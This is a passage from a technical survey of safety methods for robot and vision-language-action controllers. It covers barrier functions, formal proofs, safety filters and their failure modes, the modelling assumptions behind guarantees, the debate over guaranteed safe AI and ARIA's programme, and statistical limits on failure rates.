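wherever h is at least zero, for some positive α. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly, and at the edge it may not move outward at all. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative. For motion in steps, the matching condition is h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x(t)), with γ between 0 and 1.

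A good barrier function h has to take the robot's physical limits into account. Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle at speed v = 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2 · 4) = 0.5 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the obstacle, h = d − v²/8 is a better choice than h = d, because d is still positive at 0.3 metres, when a collision is already unavoidable.

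Delay and measurement error increase the distance at which the robot must start braking. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, the robot travels another 0.2 metres at full speed before it slows. If the sensor can overestimate the distance by 0.1 metres, the robot needs another 0.1 metres of margin. It must therefore start braking when the measured distance is 0.8 metres.

| Speed | Braking | Delay of 0.1 s | Distance error | Total |
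|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.325 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.125 m | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.525 m |

Each term depends on an assumption. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 1.3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it still waits until the obstacle is 0.8 metres away, it can hit it at 1.4 metres per second. If the braking decision comes from an image 0.3 seconds old, as the last action in a VLA's chunk may, the robot has already travelled 0.6 metres since the image was taken.

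### A proof with no time limit

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extended this kind of reasoning to a car that follows another in a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. In the model, the car in front may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment. The following car makes decisions at intervals that may vary but never exceed T seconds, and it can always brake with a deceleration of at least b.

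The proof relies on a condition that stays true throughout the drive: if both cars braked now, the front car as hard as it can and the following car only at b, they would stop without touching. For example, if both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and b is 5 metres per second squared, the following car needs 90 metres to stop. A front car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs only 56 metres, so the gap between the cars must be more than 34 metres.

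The following car may choose an acceleration a only if the condition will still hold at its next decision. If the car is still moving by then, this requires an extra distance of

(1 + a/b) · (v·T + a·T²/2)

With a = 0, this is v·T, the delay term from the braking example. If the robot accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, the term grows from 0.2 to 0.315 metres, because the robot travels farther and then brakes from a higher speed.

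The condition holds at the start, and every permitted decision preserves it, so it holds for a trip of any length. The proof treats speeds, reaction times and braking forces as symbols, so it covers all their values within the stated constraints. KeYmaera X checked the main theorem for the car behind in about 15 seconds, but people had to find the condition first.

Prebet and colleagues then examined neural networks that choose between braking, coasting and accelerating. A verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of states in which the first network's decisions broke the rule. In 1,000 simulated runs where the front car braked hard, the car controlled by this network crashed 99.6% of the time, although timely braking would have prevented a crash from every starting state. The front car had rarely braked hard in training.

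The second network had only two layers of 16 neurons and trained with frequent emergency braking. It did not crash in any of 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with unsafe decisions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a hard-braking car. In 40 of these cases, the simulated car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The full-braking crashes disappeared with finer time steps, so they were simulator errors, but in almost all cases the crash caused by the network's own decision remained.

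The case study's original networks also violated the theorem's assumption that braking slows the car, so the theorem did not apply to them. Their "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second would speed up if braking lowered its target from 20 to 15.

### Guaranteeing safety without understanding the policy

Neither network was safe by itself, but the theorem still covers the modelled car if a monitor checks each of the network's decisions against the rule and makes the car brake when a decision breaks it. With a monitor, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. These results were measured with a Python version of the monitor that was not formally verified.

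A Simplex design combines a capable but unproven controller, a simple fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. The rule allows a proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still keep the robot safe.

The safety proof assumes nothing about the unproven controller, so it would hold even if that controller produced random numbers, and it can cover a VLA of any size. The controller still determines how often the fallback intervenes and whether the robot completes its task. The design also requires a fallback that is safe in practice. A wheeled robot can brake, but switching off a drone's motors is not a safe fallback because the drone would fall.

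Replacing the whole action is often unnecessary. If a policy ranks several actions, a shield can choose the highest-ranked one that passes the check. If the actions are continuous, a safety filter can look for the smallest sufficient change:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

For many robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the command u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within milliseconds.

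With the factor 1.8 in its policy, the shelf robot's first command from x = 2 metres was 3.6 metres, which drove it into the shelf. If h = x + 0.5 is the distance to the shelf and γ = 0.5, the filter limits each command to half of h. It changes only the first two commands, so the robot moves from x = 2 metres to 0.75 and then to 0.125. After that, the policy's own commands satisfy the condition, and the robot settles at its stopping point.

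When a robot can move in more than one direction, the filter removes only the unsafe part of a command. Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres from a wall and the policy commands 0.3 metres per second towards the wall and 0.1 metres per second along it. With α = 2 per second, the approach speed may be at most 0.2 metres per second, so the filter reduces it to that limit and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

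This kind of filter works only if every safe state has at least one permitted command that meets the condition. A function h with this property is called a control barrier function. Li and colleagues show how a verifier can check the property under motor limits. Since dh/dt is linear in the command, the best command lies at a corner of the permitted range. For an arm with seven joints, each with its own speed limit, the verifier has to consider 128 corners instead of infinitely many commands.

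### Filters on vision-language-action models

A safety filter for a vision-language-action (VLA) model first has to turn camera images into a barrier function. VLSA, a 2025 system also called AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify the object the robot is most likely to hit. It encloses that object and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. Three filters from 2026 address weaknesses in this design.

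*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds from collisions. Depth sensors mark which parts of the workspace are occupied, and the program solves Poisson's equation in the free space. Like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are kept at zero degrees, the solution is zero on every obstacle and positive everywhere else, so it can serve as h for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles to cover the gaps between the points. Updating a grid with 1-centimetre spacing across the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds. Combining a 3-centimetre grid with a finer one around the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

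In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and track the obstacle by following points in the camera image. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds to compute on a laptop processor.

An attention head is a small part of a network that, here, weights regions of the image. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Model Already Knows* that one attention head in π0.5 indicates which object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every other object as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at each step.

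All three filters were tested with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the LIBERO tasks. The table shows rates without and with each filter. The KNOWS figures are averages over its four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA, rerun by Wilkinson and colleagues | static | 77% → 27% | 49% → 68% | 18% → 54% |
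| VLPSA | static | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% | 18% → 52% |
| KNOWS | static | 82% → 27% | 56% → 69% | 16% → 57% |
| KNOWS | moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% | 21% → 56% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | static | 83% → 27% | 60% → 60% | 15% → 52% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | moving | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% | 29% → 50% |

The rows from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers define collisions differently. Agarwal and Raghunathan count an episode as a collision if the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre. Counting only recorded contacts with the robot lowers the collision rate around moving obstacles from 54% to 13%. Wilkinson and colleagues also gave their filters the correct obstacle labels, which a deployed robot would have to infer.

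Filtering did not generally reduce task success, partly because a collision can make a task fail. An exception was VLPSA on tasks that varied the object to pick up, where it lowered overall success from 50% to 39%, although collision-free success rose from 21% to 38%. Fewer collisions did not always mean more collision-free successes, as VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but about the same rate of collision-free success.

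All the rates in the table are measurements, and the only proofs concern idealised versions of the filters. VLPSA's guarantee requires that the sensors never underestimate an obstacle, that the arm follows its commanded speeds closely enough, and that a held object does not slip beyond its assumed outline. Agarwal and Raghunathan's guarantee requires a stationary obstacle, exact knowledge of its shape and the arm's state, and continuous correction. The deployed filter does not meet these assumptions, so Agarwal and Raghunathan treat the reduction in collisions as an empirical result. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate, because it simplifies the condition for keeping two ellipsoids apart.

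There is less evidence from real robots. On a small arm with four placement tasks, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter reduced episodes in which the arm touched the obstacle from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues showed an arm putting a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The barrier value stayed positive throughout, but they did not report a success rate for the real arm.

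### How filters fail

Sometimes no safe action is left. If an obstacle appears 30 centimetres in front of the robot from the braking example, stopping in time would require a deceleration of 6.7 metres per second squared, but the brakes provide only 4. Wilkinson and colleagues report the same problem with fast obstacles, which an arm could avoid only by exceeding its speed limits. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the software needs another rule for choosing an action. KNOWS stops the arm. The current version of Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the policy's unfiltered action, even though the danger may be greatest at that moment. Stopping is a safer default, but it does not help if the obstacle is moving towards the arm.

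Constraints can also conflict even if each can be met alone. Suppose a gripper has a wall 5 centimetres in front of it and a box 5 centimetres behind it, approaching at 0.3 metres per second. With α = 2, the wall constraint limits the gripper to 0.1 metres per second forwards, but the box constraint requires at least 0.2. If the gripper has no room to move sideways, no command satisfies both. A filter can relax the goal of following the policy's path, but that does not create a safe command. Engineers would have to prove that some command satisfies all the constraints together.

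A filter cannot protect against an obstacle that its sensors miss or its software misidentifies. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal and Raghunathan's system gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name and guarded a different object. Position errors also reduced the filter's benefit, by about a quarter when the ellipsoid representing the obstacle was shifted 5 centimetres, and by almost three quarters when the obstacle itself moved 5 centimetres and the ellipsoid stayed behind.

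Better perception would prevent only some of the collisions. In a test with an obstacle that moved 30 centimetres, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter had a collision rate of 22%. When the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and motion, which no real camera provides, the rate was still 18%. One likely reason is that the filter only approximates how the joints move when the gripper follows a command. It also leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected.

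Unmodelled body parts also cause collisions in other filters. KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park and colleagues observed occasional collisions involving the elbow and upper arm. Adding the wrist and forearm to a gripper-only version of Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter lowered the collision rate with static obstacles from 31% to 25%. Picking up an object also changes the robot's effective shape. Without points on the held object, VLPSA's collision rate rose from 9% to 23%.

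Deadlock is a failure in which the robot stays safe but stops making progress. If the policy drives the gripper straight at an obstacle, the smallest safe change is to slow it down, so the gripper creeps closer and never goes around. Because the filter evaluates only the next action, it can't plan a detour. Wilkinson and colleagues saw such failures, particularly when the arm was holding an object. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's static tests, the share of episodes that avoided the obstacle without completing the task rose from 1.5% to 22%, though deadlock may not explain all of them.

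### Training policies to withstand interventions

A filter's correction can also put the robot in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the policy's next action may be useless. The policy's own errors cause the same mismatch between training and deployment. If the policy outputs actions in chunks, it does not observe the correction until the next chunk begins.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied demonstrations help. A real arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task. For the ordinary policy, people demonstrated only direct paths. For the "diverse" policy, 150 of the demonstrations followed curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present. For the "avoidance" policy, 150 went over or around an obstacle.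 The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Diverse, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

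Without a filter, the ordinary π0.5 policy completed the sponge task in 30% of runs but hit the obstacle every time. The filter prevented every collision but reduced success to one run in 20. With the same amount of data, diverse demonstrations raised success to 65% and avoidance demonstrations raised it to 75%. In another test, π0.5 learned the drawer task from 100 ordinary demonstrations together with 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task. It succeeded safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary training, so some of the benefit carried over between tasks.

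Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations the robot meets under filtering, if the added demonstrations are closer to those situations than the ordinary ones are. The theorem does not bound the success rate, and nobody can check its assumption before deploying the filter. The measured rates are also imprecise, because each setting had only 20 runs. For example, 15 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and 20 runs without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate of 10%.

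Varied training did not make the filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter on the sponge task, the diverse policy avoided collisions in 80% of runs and the avoidance policy in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35% without the filter, but both policies avoided all collisions when it was on.

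## From a proof about a model to a claim about the world

Every proof in the preceding sections, including those about safety filters, is about a set of equations. To conclude that a real robot is safe, an engineer needs four more premises that the proof cannot establish. The table lists them for the shelf robot.

| Premise | For the shelf robot | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: the model includes everything the plant can do | disturbances shift the robot by at most 1 cm per step | the wheels stick |
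| Sensing: the sensed state is close to the true one | the camera's distance error is at most 2 cm | reflective film covers the shelf |
| Computation: the code runs as modelled | at each step, the robot receives a new command equal to half the observed distance | a command arrives late |
| Requirement: meeting it prevents the harm | the robot never drives as far as the shelf | someone is standing in front of the shelf |

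If the premises about dynamics, sensing and computation hold, the model contains every run the real robot could produce. The proof shows that every run in the model meets the requirement. If meeting the requirement rules out the harm of concern, no run of the real robot will cause that harm.

The model may include runs that never happen, as long as it includes every run that can. But the more runs it includes, the harder it is to prove anything about it. An engineer could allow for the reflective film by raising the assumed camera error from 2 to 60 centimetres. The assumption would then be true, but the model would include runs in which the robot hits the shelf, so the proof would fail.

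*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for cases where an engineer knows only that the model is probably right. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, that is about 61% for 500 steps. The rule assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, or 50% in this example.

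### Friction, contact and wear

The shelf robot's disturbance bound of 1 centimetre might come from measuring a hundred moves of 50 centimetres. Near its stopping point, the robot makes much smaller moves, and real wheels do not turn until the motor overcomes static friction. Suppose that commands below 3 centimetres have no effect. If the camera underestimates the distance by 2 centimetres, the robot can get stuck almost 8 centimetres from its stopping point, although the proof gave a limit of 6. The model treats this lost motion as a disturbance as large as the command, which tests with long moves would not have revealed.

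Even under the measured conditions, future errors can exceed the largest error so far. If all errors come independently from the same distribution, the next one has a 2 in 101 chance of falling outside the range of the first 100. Over the next 50 moves, the chance that at least one falls outside is about 56%. Conformal prediction is a general method based on this kind of ranking argument.

Engineers can get a firmer bound if they know how quickly the error can change. Suppose the error is at most 1 centimetre in tests with loads of 0, 5 and 10 kilograms, and changes by at most 0.2 centimetres per kilogram. Then the error is at most 1.5 centimetres at any load in between. But the limit on the rate of change is another assumption, and it fails if the wheels grip at one load and slip at a slightly higher one. Wear can also make any of these bounds wrong after the measurements end.

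Contact is especially hard to model. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which according to Ammann was good enough to beat most people. But the approximation has no certified error bound, so winning matches does not establish the premise about dynamics.

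Hardware tests can also leave out important effects. Supporting part of a lunar rover's weight on Earth reduces the load on its wheels, but doesn't reproduce how soil behaves in low gravity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, cite experiments on aircraft that briefly reproduced low gravity. Because the soil behaved differently, the wheels had less traction and sank deeper than in ground tests with the same wheel load.

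Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for capturing space debris. Engineers had formalised 20 requirements for the arm, including limits on force and rules for choosing a grasping point. Requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical testbed, though software monitors did detect the faults the engineers had deliberately introduced.

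Developers can also learn the model itself from data. This may reduce the mismatch, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that someone still has to check the learned model against reality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) goes further, saying that the gap between simulation and reality can never fully close. A proof can tolerate this gap if the model's maximum error is known. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn models with a measurable error, but a measured error becomes a bound only with assumptions like those above.

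### Late commands and rounding errors

A proof in continuous time assumes that the controller responds at every instant. For example, the controller u = −16x stabilizes the plant dx/dt = u in continuous time. A computer that reads x every 0.1 seconds and holds its command in between multiplies x by −0.6 each time, so the loop is still stable. If an update comes 0.1 seconds late, the old command acts for twice as long and multiplies x by −2.2. The loop recovers from one late update, but if every second update is late, the magnitude of x grows by 32% with each pair of updates. The proof therefore has to include the sampling interval and a limit on how often updates may be late.

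Rounding can also break a proof. Suppose a program keeps time by adding 0.02 seconds at every step and stores the total in single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits. As the total grows, so do the gaps between the numbers the format can represent. After about five days, adding 0.02 no longer changes the total, and the clock stops. Any speed the program then calculates from elapsed time is meaningless. This cannot happen in the proof, which uses real numbers.

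Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions about neural networks are irrelevant if they assume exact real arithmetic, because computers round numbers. This claim is too strong for small controllers, where an engineer can bound the rounding error and treat it as another disturbance. A useful bound is much harder to obtain for a network with billions of parameters.

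Formal methods have their best record on the premise about computation. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, that verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs of such components assume that the hardware works as specified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

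### Bounds on the error in the sensed state

A perception guarantee, like the camera's contract described earlier, limits the estimate's error only while the robot stays in a stated domain, such as "within 3 metres of the stopping point, with the warehouse lights on". Outside that domain, the error can be arbitrarily large.

Early guarantees for camera-based control assumed such a bound. In 2021, Sarah Dean, Ryan Cosner and their colleagues developed measurement-robust barrier functions, which strengthen the barrier condition so that it holds for every state consistent with the measurement. Suppose a filter limits the shelf robot's command to half its distance from the shelf. If the camera measures 50 centimetres and may be off by 2, the robot could be as close as 48 centimetres, so the limit falls from 25 to 24.

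Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) point out in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that such a function may not exist if the error bound is too large. For example, suppose a drone hovering between two walls estimates that it is 20 centimetres from each, but the estimate can be off by 25 centimetres. The drone may be touching either wall, so in a gust no single command is certain to keep it off both. Lin and colleagues cite two extensions from 2025, one that does not need a fixed error bound in advance and one that adapts to make the filter less cautious.

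Lin and colleagues used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which normally assumes that the controller knows the true state. They fixed the controller and let an imaginary opponent choose both the disturbance and the estimation error at every moment, within stated bounds. If the opponent cannot force a failure from a given starting state, no real sequence of disturbances and estimation errors within those bounds can cause one.

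In one of Lin and colleagues' case studies, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and tested bounds that covered increasing shares of them. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds with bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors. With 99.7% coverage, the original formula was unsafe, but some versions that weighted position and heading differently remained safe. If the formula reacts too strongly to position, the aircraft overcorrects when its position estimate is wrong, and if it reacts too strongly to heading, the aircraft can drift off course while it appears to be aligned.

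The 99.68% is the share of images with errors inside the bounds, not the probability of staying on the runway. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. One large error would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not cover such a run. The errors come from simulated images, and a wet runway or a dirty lens could make them larger.

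The other case study is a simulated lunar rover that drives at night. With the headlights off, the bound on its position error grows by 10 centimetres per second along each axis. Turning the headlights on resets the error but uses a lot of energy. For each state, Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark, and their policy turns the lights on before that time runs out. The lights had to come on slightly earlier with a neural controller than with the planner it had learned to imitate, because of imitation errors and loose bounds on the network's output.

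Random testing missed many of the dangerous states. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random estimation errors from each starting state on a grid. The results had stabilised after a tenth of the runs, so more runs of the same kind would probably not have helped. Random errors partly cancel out, while the worst-case errors all push the rover towards an obstacle. On a simplified rover task, the region that NNV, a popular set-based verification tool, marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one marked by Lin and colleagues' method. But both plants in the case studies have only three state variables, and their method depends on a grid.

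### Why no formula defines an image of a person

Position and heading are numbers, so an engineer can measure how wrong an estimate is. If a robot has to stop for people, the proof needs the premise that its perception module detects a person in every image that contains one. A verifier would need a definition of that set of images, but no known rule about pixel values includes someone half hidden behind a pallet and someone bending down while excluding a poster of a person and a coat on a hook. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes this as a common limit of formal verification, because semantic properties typically have no analytical form. A neural network can approximate such a rule, but then the network itself needs verifying.

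One substitute is a generative image model, a network that turns a few numbers, such as a person's position and the brightness of the lights, into an image. A verifier can then check the detector on every image the generator can produce. The proof does not cover postures or clothing that the generator never produces.

Restricting the domain is often more practical. A warehouse can require everyone to wear a vest with a printed marker, because the marker is much easier to define than a person. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend stating the requirement for the whole system. "Keep 2 metres away from people" refers to positions in the world, so it does not need a definition of a correct detection. The proof still needs a limit on how often or for how long the detector may miss someone.

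A third option is a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether the premises still hold. Each distance that the shelf robot observes should be half the previous one, give or take 5 centimetres (2 for each camera reading and 1 for disturbances). A larger deviation proves that an assumption is false, and a fallback can then stop the robot. But this monitor would miss the reflective film, because a camera that adds 60 centimetres to every distance still produces readings that halve at each step. The robot would hit the shelf without an alarm. Detecting this constant error requires another sensor, such as a laser that measures the distance independently.

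*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases in which a robot confidently acts on a false picture of the world while its software keeps running normally. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot needs 95 centimetres to stop safely, but part of the aisle is hidden, so it can rely on only 80. If an outdated map shows the aisle as clear, the planner and the motor controller may both accept the move. The paper describes a check that authorises an action only if it is safe in every state the robot might be in, and that allows for more possible states as the information ages. This works only if the software can track how old or unreliable its information is. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), software can do little to reject doubtful actions when the large model proposing them does not express its uncertainty reliably.

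### Hazards that depend on meaning

The filters for VLAs in the previous section prevent only collisions, so they would allow a robot to carry a full glass over a laptop. Gu, Cheng and Gao (2026), in *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, address such hazards for a robot with two arms. A language model identifies unsafe arrangements of the objects in a three-dimensional map, and a barrier-function filter enforces the resulting rules together with ordinary collision limits. In the laptop example, the barrier function could be the horizontal distance between the glass and the laptop, minus 10 centimetres. Once the rule has this form, the mathematics is the same as for collisions.

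Gu and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed safe operation, but the guarantee covers only the rules that the language model produces and the objects on the map. If a tea towel hides the laptop and it is missing from the map, the filter enforces no rule about it. The rule can also be too strict, for example when the glass is empty and therefore harmless.

A written rule usually stands in for the harm that people want to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system optimised to satisfy the rule can still cause the harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a policy trained to deliver drinks quickly might obey the distance rule by carrying the glass 11 centimetres to the side of the laptop, where a spill would still reach it. The paper's own examples show that requirements are much harder to formalise for a home. It proposes a ranked set of formal rules for a self-driving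 car, but for a household robot it lists goals such as adapting to people's needs and "ensuring no harm comes to humans", without defining them formally.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of proof to powerful AI systems in general, including robots. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. The shelf robot's proof has the same three components on a tiny scale.

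They first argue that testing can miss serious failures and becomes less informative when conditions change. If drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, a million safe miles no longer predict how safe the next million will be. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

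Like a safety filter, the approach does not require anyone to understand the neural network. The world model can include uncertainty, for example by allowing a person to move in any of several ways without assigning a probability to each. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety argument relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit so that others can examine them. They also argue that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

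This last step needs more support. The 300 warehouse trials described earlier support a claim about the collision rate without any model of the robot's dynamics. That claim assumes that later conditions resemble those in the trials, which an engineer may find easier to justify than equations for a kitchen.

### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann replies to, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees. Dickson argues that proofs work on symbols with complete rules, while models of physical systems are approximations. Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly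 what could go wrong.

Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the proposal. Dickson thought its advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities, so the goal is a quantified level of risk. Hatfield-Dodds considers it intractable to formally verify the weights of large models, and Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper that lets an AI system's solution affect the world only if it comes with a valid proof of safety.

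Ammann's main answer to Dickson is that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the true value is 20, and it does not require measuring the starting conditions completely. If observations fall outside the model's range, a monitor can switch to a backup controller, as in a Simplex design. The proof may then need to cover only the next few steps.

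In another comment on the reply, a critic who had attended the workshop behind the original paper dismissed the idea that such models could be both sound and informative. The critic also argued that a real guarantee would make run-time monitoring pointless. That objection is weak, because a conditional guarantee is more useful when something checks its conditions. It is harder to answer the critic's complaint that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to powerful AI in general to argue that it is important.

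Ammann says the approach suits domains with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. By this standard, a robot in a fenced factory cell is a good candidate and a household robot is a poor one, although the original paper includes household robots among its examples.

### ARIA's change of course

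The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann does now. ARIA cancelled a plan to spend £18 million of the programme's money on specialised machine learning. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed seemed likely to arrive without its help.

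The revised plan of May 2026 moves that money to tools that let AI agents and people write and check formal models. The programme had focused on controlling physical systems, but its first applications are now in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple expects faster feedback. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers for powerful AI has become less likely. Robotics in human environments appears only in a list of possible applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

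Cybersecurity may bring results sooner, but it does little to test the premise critics doubt most. A formal model of a program can match the program very closely, while a model of a robot must also cover its tyres, the floor and the objects it touches. A verified firewall would show that AI can help produce useful proofs, an aim Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports. The revised plan partly matches the critics' view of where the difficulty lies. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to find. The plan also lists as unsolved Dickson's earlier question of how an outsider can know that a proof refers to the machine in question.

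### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that a proof applies to a model, and even the workshop critic calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea. They disagree about whether a model can be broad enough to cover what actually happens in an open environment and still narrow enough to prove anything useful. The shelf robot's model meets both conditions, because the proof that the robot avoids the shelf holds for any assumed camera error below 48 centimetres, and the actual error in normal use is at most 2 centimetres. Nobody has shown that a model can meet both conditions for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

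An experiment could settle this for a particular robot, though more argument is unlikely to. The robot's developers would publish the model and its bounds in advance, prove an important requirement, and count how often the robot leaves those bounds during months of ordinary use. The workshop critic has asked for a demonstration project, but ARIA's verified software will not provide one for robots.

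*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) takes a middle position. It reserves formal proofs for situations with explicit assumptions, such as collisions between road users who obey the rules, and aims for a provable limit on the whole system's probability of failure.

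## What tests and statistics can establish

When a policy is too large to verify, engineers can still test it. They run the robot many times, count the failures and calculate which failure rates are compatible with that count.

### Counting failures

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, engineers can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. For small p, the limit is

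p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n. This gives the earlier limit of 1% after 300 clean warehouse trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs, which take 104 days around the clock at five minutes each. If one run fails, the required total rises to about 47,000. The 95% means that if many teams tested their robots this way, at most 5% of them would state a limit below their robot's true failure rate.

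When some runs fail, engineers usually report a confidence interval for the success rate. If a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval of 78% to 97%, so the robot might fail as rarely as once in 30 runs or more often than once in five.

Halving the width of a success rate's confidence interval takes about four times as many runs. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) reports an interval of 48 to 74% for one robot, which succeeded in 31 of 50 simulated runs, and 51 to 65% for another, which succeeded in 116 of 200. When Gupta limited the first robot's movements, its success rate fell from 62% to 56%. Gupta calls this no significant degradation, but with 50 runs in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 13.

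### What the count assumes

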